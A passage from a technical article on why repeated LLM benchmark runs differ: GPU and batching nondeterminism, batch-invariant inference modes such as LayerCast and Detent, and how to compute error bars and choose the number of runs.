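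Horace He tested this explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by asking it 1,000 times at temperature 0 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". When he replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

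This is good evidence against the timing explanation, because the threads still ran concurrently after the change. It covers only one prompt and one model, so it is weak evidence of how often answers differ in general. But others have since found the same pattern. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests of SGLang with a smaller Qwen model and three different attention kernels. In normal mode, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs for the same input. With batch-invariant kernels, the outputs were always identical.

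Timing can still matter in some setups. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that some kernels that split sums combine the pieces with atomic adds. Verma found that about 0.86% of greedy answers changed between reruns with the same attention software, but didn't isolate the cause.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

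Most rounding differences don't change the text, because the most likely token usually leads by a wide margin. Yuan and colleagues recorded the token probabilities at a point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

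Cooper and colleagues measured how often tokens are this close. They define the margin at position t as

g(t) = ℓ₁(t) − ℓ₂(t),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the highest and second-highest scores before the softmax. A margin of 0.1 means that the top token is about 10.5% more likely than the runner-up, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. In this lower range, the share of positions with a margin below x is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17.

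A token flips when the hardware shifts the margin by more than the margin itself, in the runner-up's favour. If Δ is the shift, the chance of a flip at one position is

p = ½ E[P(g < |Δ|)],

and the chance that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L. In BF16, moving to a different type of GPU shifted the margin by a median of 0.063. Taking ρ = 0.1 and using this median for every position gives p ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003. A 10-token answer would then change about 3% of the time, a 200-token answer about 47% and a 1,000-token answer about 96%. This is only a rough calculation, and Cooper and colleagues' own predictions from the full data were typically 1.5 times the divergence they measured. But it shows why long reasoning answers are so much less stable than single-letter ones.

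Changing only the batch on one GPU has a smaller effect, leaving 95% to 99% of the BF16 margins exactly the same. Changes at the remaining positions still altered many answers. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks with three seeds each, using greedy decoding throughout. In ten of the twelve model-benchmark combinations, 6% to 25% of the comparisons between seeds on the same GPU showed different text. They attribute these differences entirely to batch composition. Someone who saw the results in a table labelled "three seeds" could easily conclude that the seed had caused them.

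Some apparent hardware effects come from a date in the prompt. Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date, so the prompt changed when a run continued past midnight. Cooper and colleagues saw divergence of up to 37.6% between GPUs from this alone, and fixed the date for their reported experiments.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared 512-token answers to 350 prompts, generated first one at a time and then with other requests in the batch. The two versions of each answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further stretch of matching text.

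### Which tokens are vulnerable

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined token probabilities, which can change even when the text doesn't. They ran ten test questions 50 times in batches of 2 to 16, alongside other randomly chosen questions, on four models and four kinds of accelerator. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed.

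The softmax explains this. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)),

and a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.06, a probability of 0.5 moves by 1.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.06 points. Fu and colleagues found that the scores before the softmax varied by similar amounts at all probabilities.

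The variation was also similar in size across the models and accelerators, and across Gemma 3 versions from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability mainly because some more often assign nearly equal probabilities to the likeliest tokens, or write longer answers. If so, an evaluator could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how vulnerable a benchmark is to this variation.

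When tokens are sampled, a small change in probability can also change which token is chosen, even with the same seed. In the example from the first section, token 1 had a probability of 0.637, so a draw of 0.638 would have selected token 2. If token 1's probability had risen to 0.640, the same draw would have selected token 1.

### How much scores moved across 12 configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects change benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on two types of GPU (L40S and A100), using two or four GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They tested each of these 12 configurations in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The benchmarks included MATH-500 and AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The next table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points.

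| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning, and their scores moved most. The abstract describes the largest figure as up to 9% variation in accuracy, which understates the spread. If 12 scores have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst are at least 17.5 points apart, or at least six of this benchmark's 30 problems. On MATH-500, which is the same size as the invented benchmark, a standard deviation of about one point corresponds to five questions.

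Answer length varied too. For both DeepSeek models, the number of tokens written for the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 in BF16. This is a serious problem for research on shortening a model's reasoning, because a change of machine could look like an improvement.

Most of these comparisons change both the hardware and the batch size, but the appendix separates them. When only the batch size changed, the DeepSeek-Qwen model's AIME scores had a standard deviation of 13.47 points on four L40S GPUs and 3.33 points on two. Each figure comes from only three runs of 30 problems, so the difference between them may be due to chance, but changing the batch size alone was enough to change the score.

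It is less clear which batch sizes are safest. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with small batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with large ones. However, Yuan and colleagues compared hardware setups at each batch size, whereas Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts in the batch. Neither result supports a general rule about batch size.

Higher precision helped much more consistently. FP32 removed the AIME variation in all four models, but it takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations. Yuan and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a single greedy run use FP32,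 and that evaluators with enough computing power sample several times and report the average with error bars.

### The effect of load on one machine

Many evaluators use the same hardware for all their runs, so only the batches change. The effect of that change can be unpredictable. In Verma's batch-context sweep, Qwen3-8B received one prompt under five conditions: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 127 other requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, which diverged from the others at token 58.

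When Verma repeated the sweep five times, even this difference disappeared, and Qwen3-8B gave the same answer throughout. Qwen3-14B gave two different answers. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, also gave two, and another, gpt-oss-20b, gave 3.8 different answers on average. Rounding might change which sub-networks process a token, but Verma didn't record whether it did. The sweep shows that the batch can change a greedy answer, and that testing one prompt once can't rule this out.

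Xin and colleagues measured the effect by running all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, through SGLang with 8 requests at a time, with 64, and with all of them at once. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively. Qwen's accuracy was 93.71%, 93.93% and 94.01% at the three loads. The lowest and highest scores differed by only four problems because most changes in the answers cancelled out or left the problem's mark unchanged.

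### Ways to make the computation repeat

The most direct remedy is to use kernels that always add numbers in the same order. For attention, this means dividing the stored tokens into pieces of a fixed size rather than a fixed number of pieces. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a standard kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

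Both major open engines offer this as an option. SGLang has the deterministic mode described in the previous section, and vLLM users can set `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page, the feature is still in beta and requires a fairly recent NVIDIA GPU. The page lists the models the developers have tested it on, including several mixture-of-experts models.

These modes are slower because they don't use kernels tuned for particular batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds for a job that standard vLLM finished in 26, and a better attention kernel cut the time to 42 seconds. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

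Another approach controls the batch shape without changing the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) distinguishes batch invariance from the weaker property of position invariance. For a given batch shape, a position-invariant kernel gives a request the same result regardless of its position in the batch or the contents of the other requests. Many fast kernels already have this property, so an engine can reproduce its results by padding every batch to a fixed size. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape, and tests this with groups of four requests.

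Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, keeps the engine's fast kernels that are already batch-invariant. It fixes the few settings that would otherwise let the batch influence the choice of kernel. Before the server starts, an automatic search selects the fastest permitted values for these settings under the expected workload.

LLM-42 generates a stretch of tokens at full speed, in whatever batches arise, then checks them by running them through the same model again in a window of fixed size, which always uses the same order of additions. If all the tokens match, the engine releases them. Otherwise, it keeps those before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check, since small errors in them could affect later tokens. More than half of the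 requests never needed a correction.

None of these methods guarantees the same text on a different type of GPU. ReproFuse, from Cooper and colleagues, is designed to produce the same text across GPU types. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32, but it also fixes the order of every addition in the model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens. It also avoids the GPU's specialised matrix units, because their internal rounding differs between GPU generations.

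The costs in the next table come from different models and workloads, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Method | What repeats | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Output under any batch, on one setup | 24–36% lower throughput on large offline jobs (Gond and colleagues); 1.59–6.34 times the normal time per token on a live server (Xin and colleagues) |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Output under any batch, on one setup | 2.83–10.3 times the normal time per token on a live server (Xin and colleagues) |
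| Detent | Output under any batch, while its settings stay fixed | 1.04–1.17 times the normal time per token |
| BlockLock | Output while the batch shape stays fixed | 5.4–6.9% more time than standard vLLM |
| LLM-42 | Output of the requests that ask for it | Depends on their share of the traffic; at most 11% of tokens recomputed |
| LayerCast | Nearly all text, across batches and GPU types, without a guarantee | 34% less memory than full FP32 |
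| ReproFuse | Linear layers, exactly, across the three GPU types tested | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

The largest slowdowns for the two engines' own deterministic modes come from overloaded servers. An evaluation can avoid overload by sending fewer requests at once. On GSM8K with 8 or 64 requests at a time, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.38 to 1.76 times as long per token as Detent, which ran within 6% of normal speed. For a benchmark of 500 questions, this delay is usually acceptable.

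LLM-42 is most attractive on a server where most requests don't need to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the eleven had to be deterministic, because the whole batch then used the slower kernels. LLM-42 reached 911 in the same test. A benchmark run on its own server gains less from LLM-42, since every request needs to be repeatable. When Xin and colleagues tested their own port of LLM-42 on a live server with all requests deterministic, its median response time was about four to five times Detent's.

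These guarantees are also incomplete. ReproFuse leaves attention and a few other operations to the engine. With ReproFuse, one GSM8K problem across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark still produced different text on different GPUs, though its final answer stayed the same. LayerCast left differences in five of the twelve, affecting at most 0.51% of problems. SGLang's deterministic mode failed when Xin and colleagues added one greedy request, or one that used `top_p`, to a batch of seeded sampling requests. The sampled outputs changed in all 20 tests, and evaluators could easily create such a batch.

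Even a perfectly repeatable engine gives only one of several possible scores. SGLang's deterministic mode and Detent each produced the same text for Qwen3-30B-A3B with 64 requests at a time as with all of them at once. But in both runs, the deterministic mode scored 93.63% and Detent scored 94.16%. This seven-problem difference is within what chance would produce, and neither engine's order of addition is more correct. An evaluator who used only one engine would report a spread of zero and would not know that the other gives a different score.

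### What identical greedy outputs imply

Suppose the invented score of 70.0 ± 0.0 came from greedy decoding, and all 500 answers matched word for word in all five runs. Greedy decoding only partly explains the match, because the computation must also have repeated exactly, or closely enough that no token changed.

Repeated runs normally give identical scores on a machine that the evaluator controls. If the harness sends the same questions in the same order to a freshly started engine that is handling no other requests, the engine will tend to form the same batches, and the kernels will then give the same results. Identical scores confirm that the setup was stable, but they don't show what the scores would be on other hardware or with a different batch size.

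On a busy shared server, the same match would be more surprising. In Xin and colleagues' tests, a change in load altered the text of 37% to 60% of the answers. If similar rates applied here, 500 long answers would almost never all match across five runs. A reviewer should then check whether the server used a batch-invariant mode, whether the answers were only a few tokens long, or whether a cache returned the first run's responses. Matching scores without matching text would be much less surprising, since dozens of answers can change while the total score barely changes.

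## How large the variation is and how many runs to make

Repeated runs of a benchmark can differ by a fraction of a point or by more than ten points, depending largely on the number of questions. A right-or-wrong verdict has a variance of at most 0.25, so the average of N independent verdicts has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/N). This maximum is 9.1 points for 30 questions, 5 for 100 and 2.2 for 500.

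### Spread between decoding seeds

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model with 20 seeds at temperature 0.8 on MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). They reported a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points, but the score on 30 questions answered independently can't have a standard deviation as high as 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest runs.

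Their later comparison of published models gives more usable numbers. It averages ten seeds on the two small benchmarks and three on MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2, 1.5B | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 73.0 ± 5.7 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 76.2 ± 4.6 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| OpenThinker, 7B | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 71.4 ± 3.9 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |

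Open-RS2 and DeepScaleR are both further-trained versions of the DeepSeek model in the first row. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Open-RS2 gained 2.6 points on AIME 2024. With these spreads, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so the gain could easily be chance. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is more than three times the corresponding standard deviation of 2.6 points, at least on these 30 problems.

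A spread can also be too large for decoding to explain. In the same comparison, SimpleRL-Zoo, trained from a small Qwen model, scored 12.0 ± 6.5 on MATH-500. For 500 independent pass/fail results that average 12%, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or 1.5 points. Three runs can overestimate a spread, but they are very unlikely to do so by a factor of four. Either the figure is a mistake or something affected whole runs at once, such as a random draw shared by every question. More runs would not fix either problem, so the evaluator should look for the cause first.

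In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models and ten reasoning strategies, such as sampling several answers and voting, on six tasks, with 30 runs of every configuration. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, the best strategy beat its closest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its rival in 88%. Running each of the two strategies once would therefore fail to put the better one ahead almost a quarter of the time. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging five independent runs of each strategy would raise the 77% to about 95%.

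They also divided the variance of individual question scores among several causes, and repetition accounted for only about 1%. That figure covers only shifts of a whole run up or down. If one question flips from right to wrong while another flips from wrong to right, the change goes into the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance, so reruns can disagree more than the 1% suggests.

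### Spread under supposedly deterministic settings

Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably remove the variation in scores. Potatmitis and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for three strategies on three benchmarks, and the scores often varied as much at 0 as at 0.7. The comparison doesn't show what caused the variation, because some strategies include random choices and hosted models add numerical effects.

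Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On some tasks, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by up to 15 points. The next table gives the share of questions on which all ten runs agreed, for prompts with worked examples. The models are now old, so these rates don't describe current services.

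| Model and task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, college mathematics | 25.0% | 0% |

Atil and colleagues also report a "best possible" accuracy, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and a "worst possible" accuracy, which counts it only if all ten did. For one model on college mathematics, these were 75% and 3%, though no run scored either. The gap between them is the share of questions that some runs got right and others got wrong, and a reader could easily mistake it for the difference between two runs' scores.

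The smaller Llama-3-8B gave deterministic results when run on local GPUs without serving optimizations. This fits the explanation that batching causes much of the variation on hosted services. Longer answers agreed less often between runs.

Safety evaluation results also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested refusals on 876 harmful prompts and found that the verdict flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Even the lower rate matters if a model has to refuse every time.

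### Graders that change their verdicts

When a language model grades the answers, the same answer can get different verdicts on different runs. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety harness from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The harness called its grader without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on individual borderline items reached about 50%.

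Tamba made 690 grader calls to two providers under several sampling settings. Temperature 0 reduced verdict flips but did not eliminate them. Even with `top_k` set to 1, which forces greedy decoding, the verdict changed on one or two of the seven borderline items.

These seven items were close to the pass mark, so they don't give a flip rate for a whole benchmark. If the verdicts on 10 of 500 questions were decided by a coin toss, they would add a standard deviation of only 0.3 points to the score. The flips matter more when a deployment decision depends on a single verdict. Tamba recommends that harnesses report grader disagreement alongside scores.

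*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a similar test in which a grader gave 30 responses numerical grades five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five grades averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. At all three temperatures, the rank correlation between the average grades and the intended level of sycophancy was about 0.88. Single grades can therefore vary a lot without making a comparison of averages much less accurate.

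### Training seeds

Variation between training runs can exceed all of this. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three versions of a Greek reasoning model that differed only in the training seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% under greedy decoding, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If the ±3.4 points of question-sampling error is a 95% margin, its standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so the variation between training runs was roughly two and a half times as large.

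The developers had already compared several data sets and training recipes. Every difference they had interpreted was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between these runs, so they withdrew five conclusions. In 41% of its responses, the low-scoring version omitted the final line that the answer format required, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

Three runs say little about the size of the spread itself. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Taking 4.4 as correct, the study estimates the number of training seeds needed for each recipe as

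n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / Δ)²,

where Δ is the difference to detect, in points. The two constants correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. A difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 seeds per recipe, and one of 3.2 points needs about 40. The developers could afford neither.

### Deriving the error bar

The law of total variance from the first section splits the uncertainty in a finished model's score into a question part and a decoding part. The evaluator can calculate both from p_i, the probability that a run gets question i marked correct, which includes any randomness in the grader. One verdict on question i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), so with N independent verdicts, decoding contributes mean[p(1 − p)]/N to the variance of the score.

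The choice of questions contributes Var(p)/N. Adding the two gives

Var(one run) = Var(p)/N + mean[p(1 − p)]/N.

If the evaluator averages R independent runs on the same questions, the decoding part shrinks and the question part does not:

Var(average of R runs) = Var(p)/N + mean[p(1 − p)]/(R × N).

For a single run, the two parts add up to p̄(1 − p̄)/N, where p̄ is the average of all the p_i. Var(p) equals mean[p²] − p̄², and mean[p(1 − p)] equals p̄ − mean[p²], so the mean[p²] terms cancel when the parts are added. You can therefore calculate the total uncertainty of one run from its score and the number of questions.

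Suppose the model in the invented example samples its answers. It always gets 300 of the 500 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 100 right. The average of p is 0.7. Var(p) is (300 × 1 + 100 × 0.25)/500 − 0.49 = 0.16, and mean[p(1 − p)] is 100 × 0.25/500 = 0.05. Dividing each by 500 and taking the square root gives the first row of the next table, in percentage points.

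| Runs averaged | Question choice | Decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.71 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 30 | 1.79 | 0.18 | 1.80 |

The last column is the standard error, the standard deviation of the estimated score. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval. Going from one run to five narrows the margin from 4.0 points to 3.6, and another 25 runs barely change it.

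### What ± 0.0 leaves out

If 70.0 ± 0.0 came from greedy decoding in a deterministic pipeline, every p_i is either 0 or 1. The decoding part is then zero and Var(p) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the standard error is 2.05 points, however many seeds the evaluator tries. The ± 0.0 in the table measures only how the score changed between runs, while a 95% interval for performance on questions of this kind is about 66% to 74%.

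Whether the error bar should include the question part depends on the claim. Wang gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where only performance on those questions matters. For such a claim, a deterministic score of 350 out of 500 has no sampling error. Most benchmark scores are used to support claims about a broader ability, so the questions must be treated as a sample. This is an idealization, because benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random from a defined population. The two-point figure therefore applies to other questions of the same kind, and the error could be much larger for a different kind.

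### Where current practice comes from

Much current practice follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which Evan Miller published while at Anthropic. Wang uses its method for estimating variance, and several later critics start from its formulas. Miller recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. The Inspect harness computes the standard error with its `stderr()` metric.

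For repeated runs, Miller averages the verdicts on each question and then computes the standard error across questions. With five runs of 500 questions, this gives 1.84 points if the model samples as described above and 2.05 if it decodes greedily. Pooling all 2,500 verdicts instead gives √(0.21/2,500), or 0.92 points, which is too low because it treats the repeated questions as 2,500 different ones.

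Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance p of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance of p is 1/12. Greedy decoding turns every p above one half into 1 and the rest into 0, which raises the variance to 1/4. Repeated runs now agree perfectly, but the variance they can't reduce has tripled. Wang observed a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The variance from decoding was larger at temperature 0.8 and the variance from the questions was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

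Miller suggests using the probability of the correct token as the score when the answer is a single token and the engine reports probabilities. This removes the variation due to decoding without repeated runs. The method doesn't work for answers that depend on a chain of reasoning.

### Small benchmarks and related questions

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated evaluations with known true accuracies and checked how often the intervals contained them. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower still on smaller benchmarks.

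The standard formula fails most obviously when a model gets everything right. For 30 correct answers out of 30, it gives 100% ± 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval based on the beta distribution, both available in the Python library SciPy. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 is about 89% to 100%. For the invented example of 350 out of 500, it is 65.8% to 73.9%, nearly the same as the standard formula's 66.0% to 74.0%.

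Ordinary standard errors can be too small when a benchmark's questions are related. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may miss all ten. Miller computed standard errors that allow for such groups and found them about three times as large as the ordinary ones on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects score variation on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary confidence intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten.

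A classical formula from survey research estimates how much such groups inflate the standard error:

inflation = √(1 + (V − 1)ρ),

where V is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74. If the 500 invented questions came in 50 groups of ten with a ρ of only 0.1, the inflation would be √1.9, and the one-run standard error would rise from 2.05 to 2.8 points. A benchmark with very few groups can't provide a reliable ρ of its own. Qiu shows that public results from earlier systems can fill the gap: on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories, ten earlier submissions predicted the inflation for a typical new one well in most designs.

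### Predicting the next run

A confidence interval concerns the underlying accuracy. Someone who wants to know what score a repeat evaluation would give needs a prediction interval. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, use

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′),

where x̄ is the mean of n runs, s is the standard deviation of their scores, n′ is the number of future runs to average, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs with a mean of 70.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, t is 2.78. The mean of another five runs should then fall within 1.8 points of 70.0, and a single further run within 3.0.

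Blackwell and colleagues ran two benchmarks about directions, one with 100 questions and one with 5,760, up to 30 times on six models. They suggest adding runs until the interval is less than one point wide. With temperature 0 and a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three runs. At a standard deviation of 1.0, the invented model would need about 34 runs, and its standard error for new questions would still be 1.8 points.

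The interval depends only on the spread between runs, so five identical runs give it a width of zero. This is a reasonable forecast for the same pipeline under the same conditions, but it doesn't account for a change in those conditions. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's, with the same temperature and seed. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small difference but larger than chance would readily explain.

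### Comparing two models

Most readers want to know which of two models is better. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator should compute the difference in score on each question and take the standard error of those differences. This is a paired comparison. It removes the variation that both models share because some questions are simply harder:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

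Suppose a second model matches the first on the 300 easy and 100 impossible questions, but has a 65% chance of answering each of the other 100 correctly. Its expected score is 73%, three points higher than the first model's. The standard error of the difference depends heavily on the analysis.

| Analysis | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.85 points | 2.57 points |
| Paired | 1.41 points | 0.67 points |

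Without pairing, a three-point difference is close to one standard error, and extra runs hardly help. With pairing, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from decoding, so averaging five runs halves it. Real models agree less closely about which questions are hard, but across more than 100,000 model pairs, Wang found that decoding still usually added more uncertainty to a paired difference than the questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang's combination of pairing and averaging reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

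Deterministic scores need the same test. Suppose greedy runs give two models 70.0 ± 0.0 and 71.0 ± 0.0, a gap of five questions. If the second model solves 25 questions that the first misses, and the first solves 20 that the second misses, the paired standard error is 1.34 points, so the one-point lead is well within chance despite the zero spread across runs. This calculation requires the per-item verdicts, because the two averages don't show how often the models disagreed.

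### Choosing the number of runs

An evaluator can choose R from a small pilot of three to five runs, with a separate seed for every request. For each question, let p̂ be the share of the R₀ pilot runs that were correct. The decoding variance per question is then

d = mean of p̂(1 − p̂) × R₀/(R₀ − 1),

and the question variance is q = p̄(1 − p̄) − d, where p̄ is the average score. A convenient rule is to make at least 10 × d/q runs. This brings the standard error within 5% of the lowest value that repetition can reach. In the invented example, d/q is 0.05/0.16, so four runs are enough. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d/q is 2 and the rule gives 20 runs. Miller calculates that four runs already achieve half of the original variance in that case, with one third as the limit, so a limited budget may justify stopping earlier.

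Calculating d from the questions is better than calculating it from the scores of the pilot runs. Five scores with a standard deviation of 1.0 are compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9. In the invented example, the question-level formula would usually come within about 3% of the right value from the same five runs. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate from scores was about 500 times that of the question-level estimate.

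For a claim about only the exact questions in a benchmark, the evaluator can find the number of runs needed by dividing the standard deviation between runs by the desired standard error and squaring the result. With a standard deviation of 5 points, which is typical of AIME 2024, a standard error of 1.5 points requires about 11 runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of AIME 2024's size, and Potamitis and colleagues calculated a minimum of nine from a power analysis based on five-point differences.

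For a comparison, the evaluator starts from the smallest difference worth detecting. Miller's formula for it, with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-positive rate, is

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/R)/N),

where ω² is the variance across questions of the difference in success probability, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' decoding variances, each calculated like d. The two invented models give 3.9 points for one run each, 2.8 for two and 1.9 for five. Two runs of each model would therefore be enough to look for a three-point difference.

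New questions, when available, are more valuable than repeated runs because they reduce both question-sampling error and decoding noise. Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point difference reliably, even with no decoding noise.

### Runs that don't count towards R

These rules assume that every run draws its samples independently. If a cache returns the first run's answers, or every run starts the sampler from the same state, five runs give no more information than one. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* includes a proof of this for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once. At temperature 0, samples that start from the same state and follow the same deterministic rule stay identical, so a vote among ten of them is no more accurate than a single answer.

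Partial copying has a milder version of the same effect. If the decoding errors of any two runs have correlation c, then R runs are worth only

R / (1 + (R − 1)c)

independent ones. With c at 0.5, five runs are worth 1.7. The correlation also makes the runs look more alike, reducing the expected variance between them by a factor of 1 − c. The evaluator therefore sees a smaller spread and divides it by too large a number, so the error bar is too small for two reasons. At c = 1 the spread is zero and R is effectively 1.

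If every request in a batch shares a seed, the verdicts on different questions can be correlated, which can make the run's score vary more than it would if they were independent. The question-level formula for d leaves out this extra variation because it assumes independent questions. Training seeds cause the same problem, since a retrained model may improve or fail on many questions at once. In both cases, the evaluator has to measure the spread from the scores of whole runs, which takes many more runs.

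Comparing the two estimates is a useful check on decoding seeds. If the run scores vary far more than √(d/N), something is affecting whole runs. If individual verdicts change in the pilot but the run scores vary far less than √(d/N), the cause may be chance or a dependence between the draws for different questions. If no verdict changes, both estimates are zero and comparing them doesn't show why.

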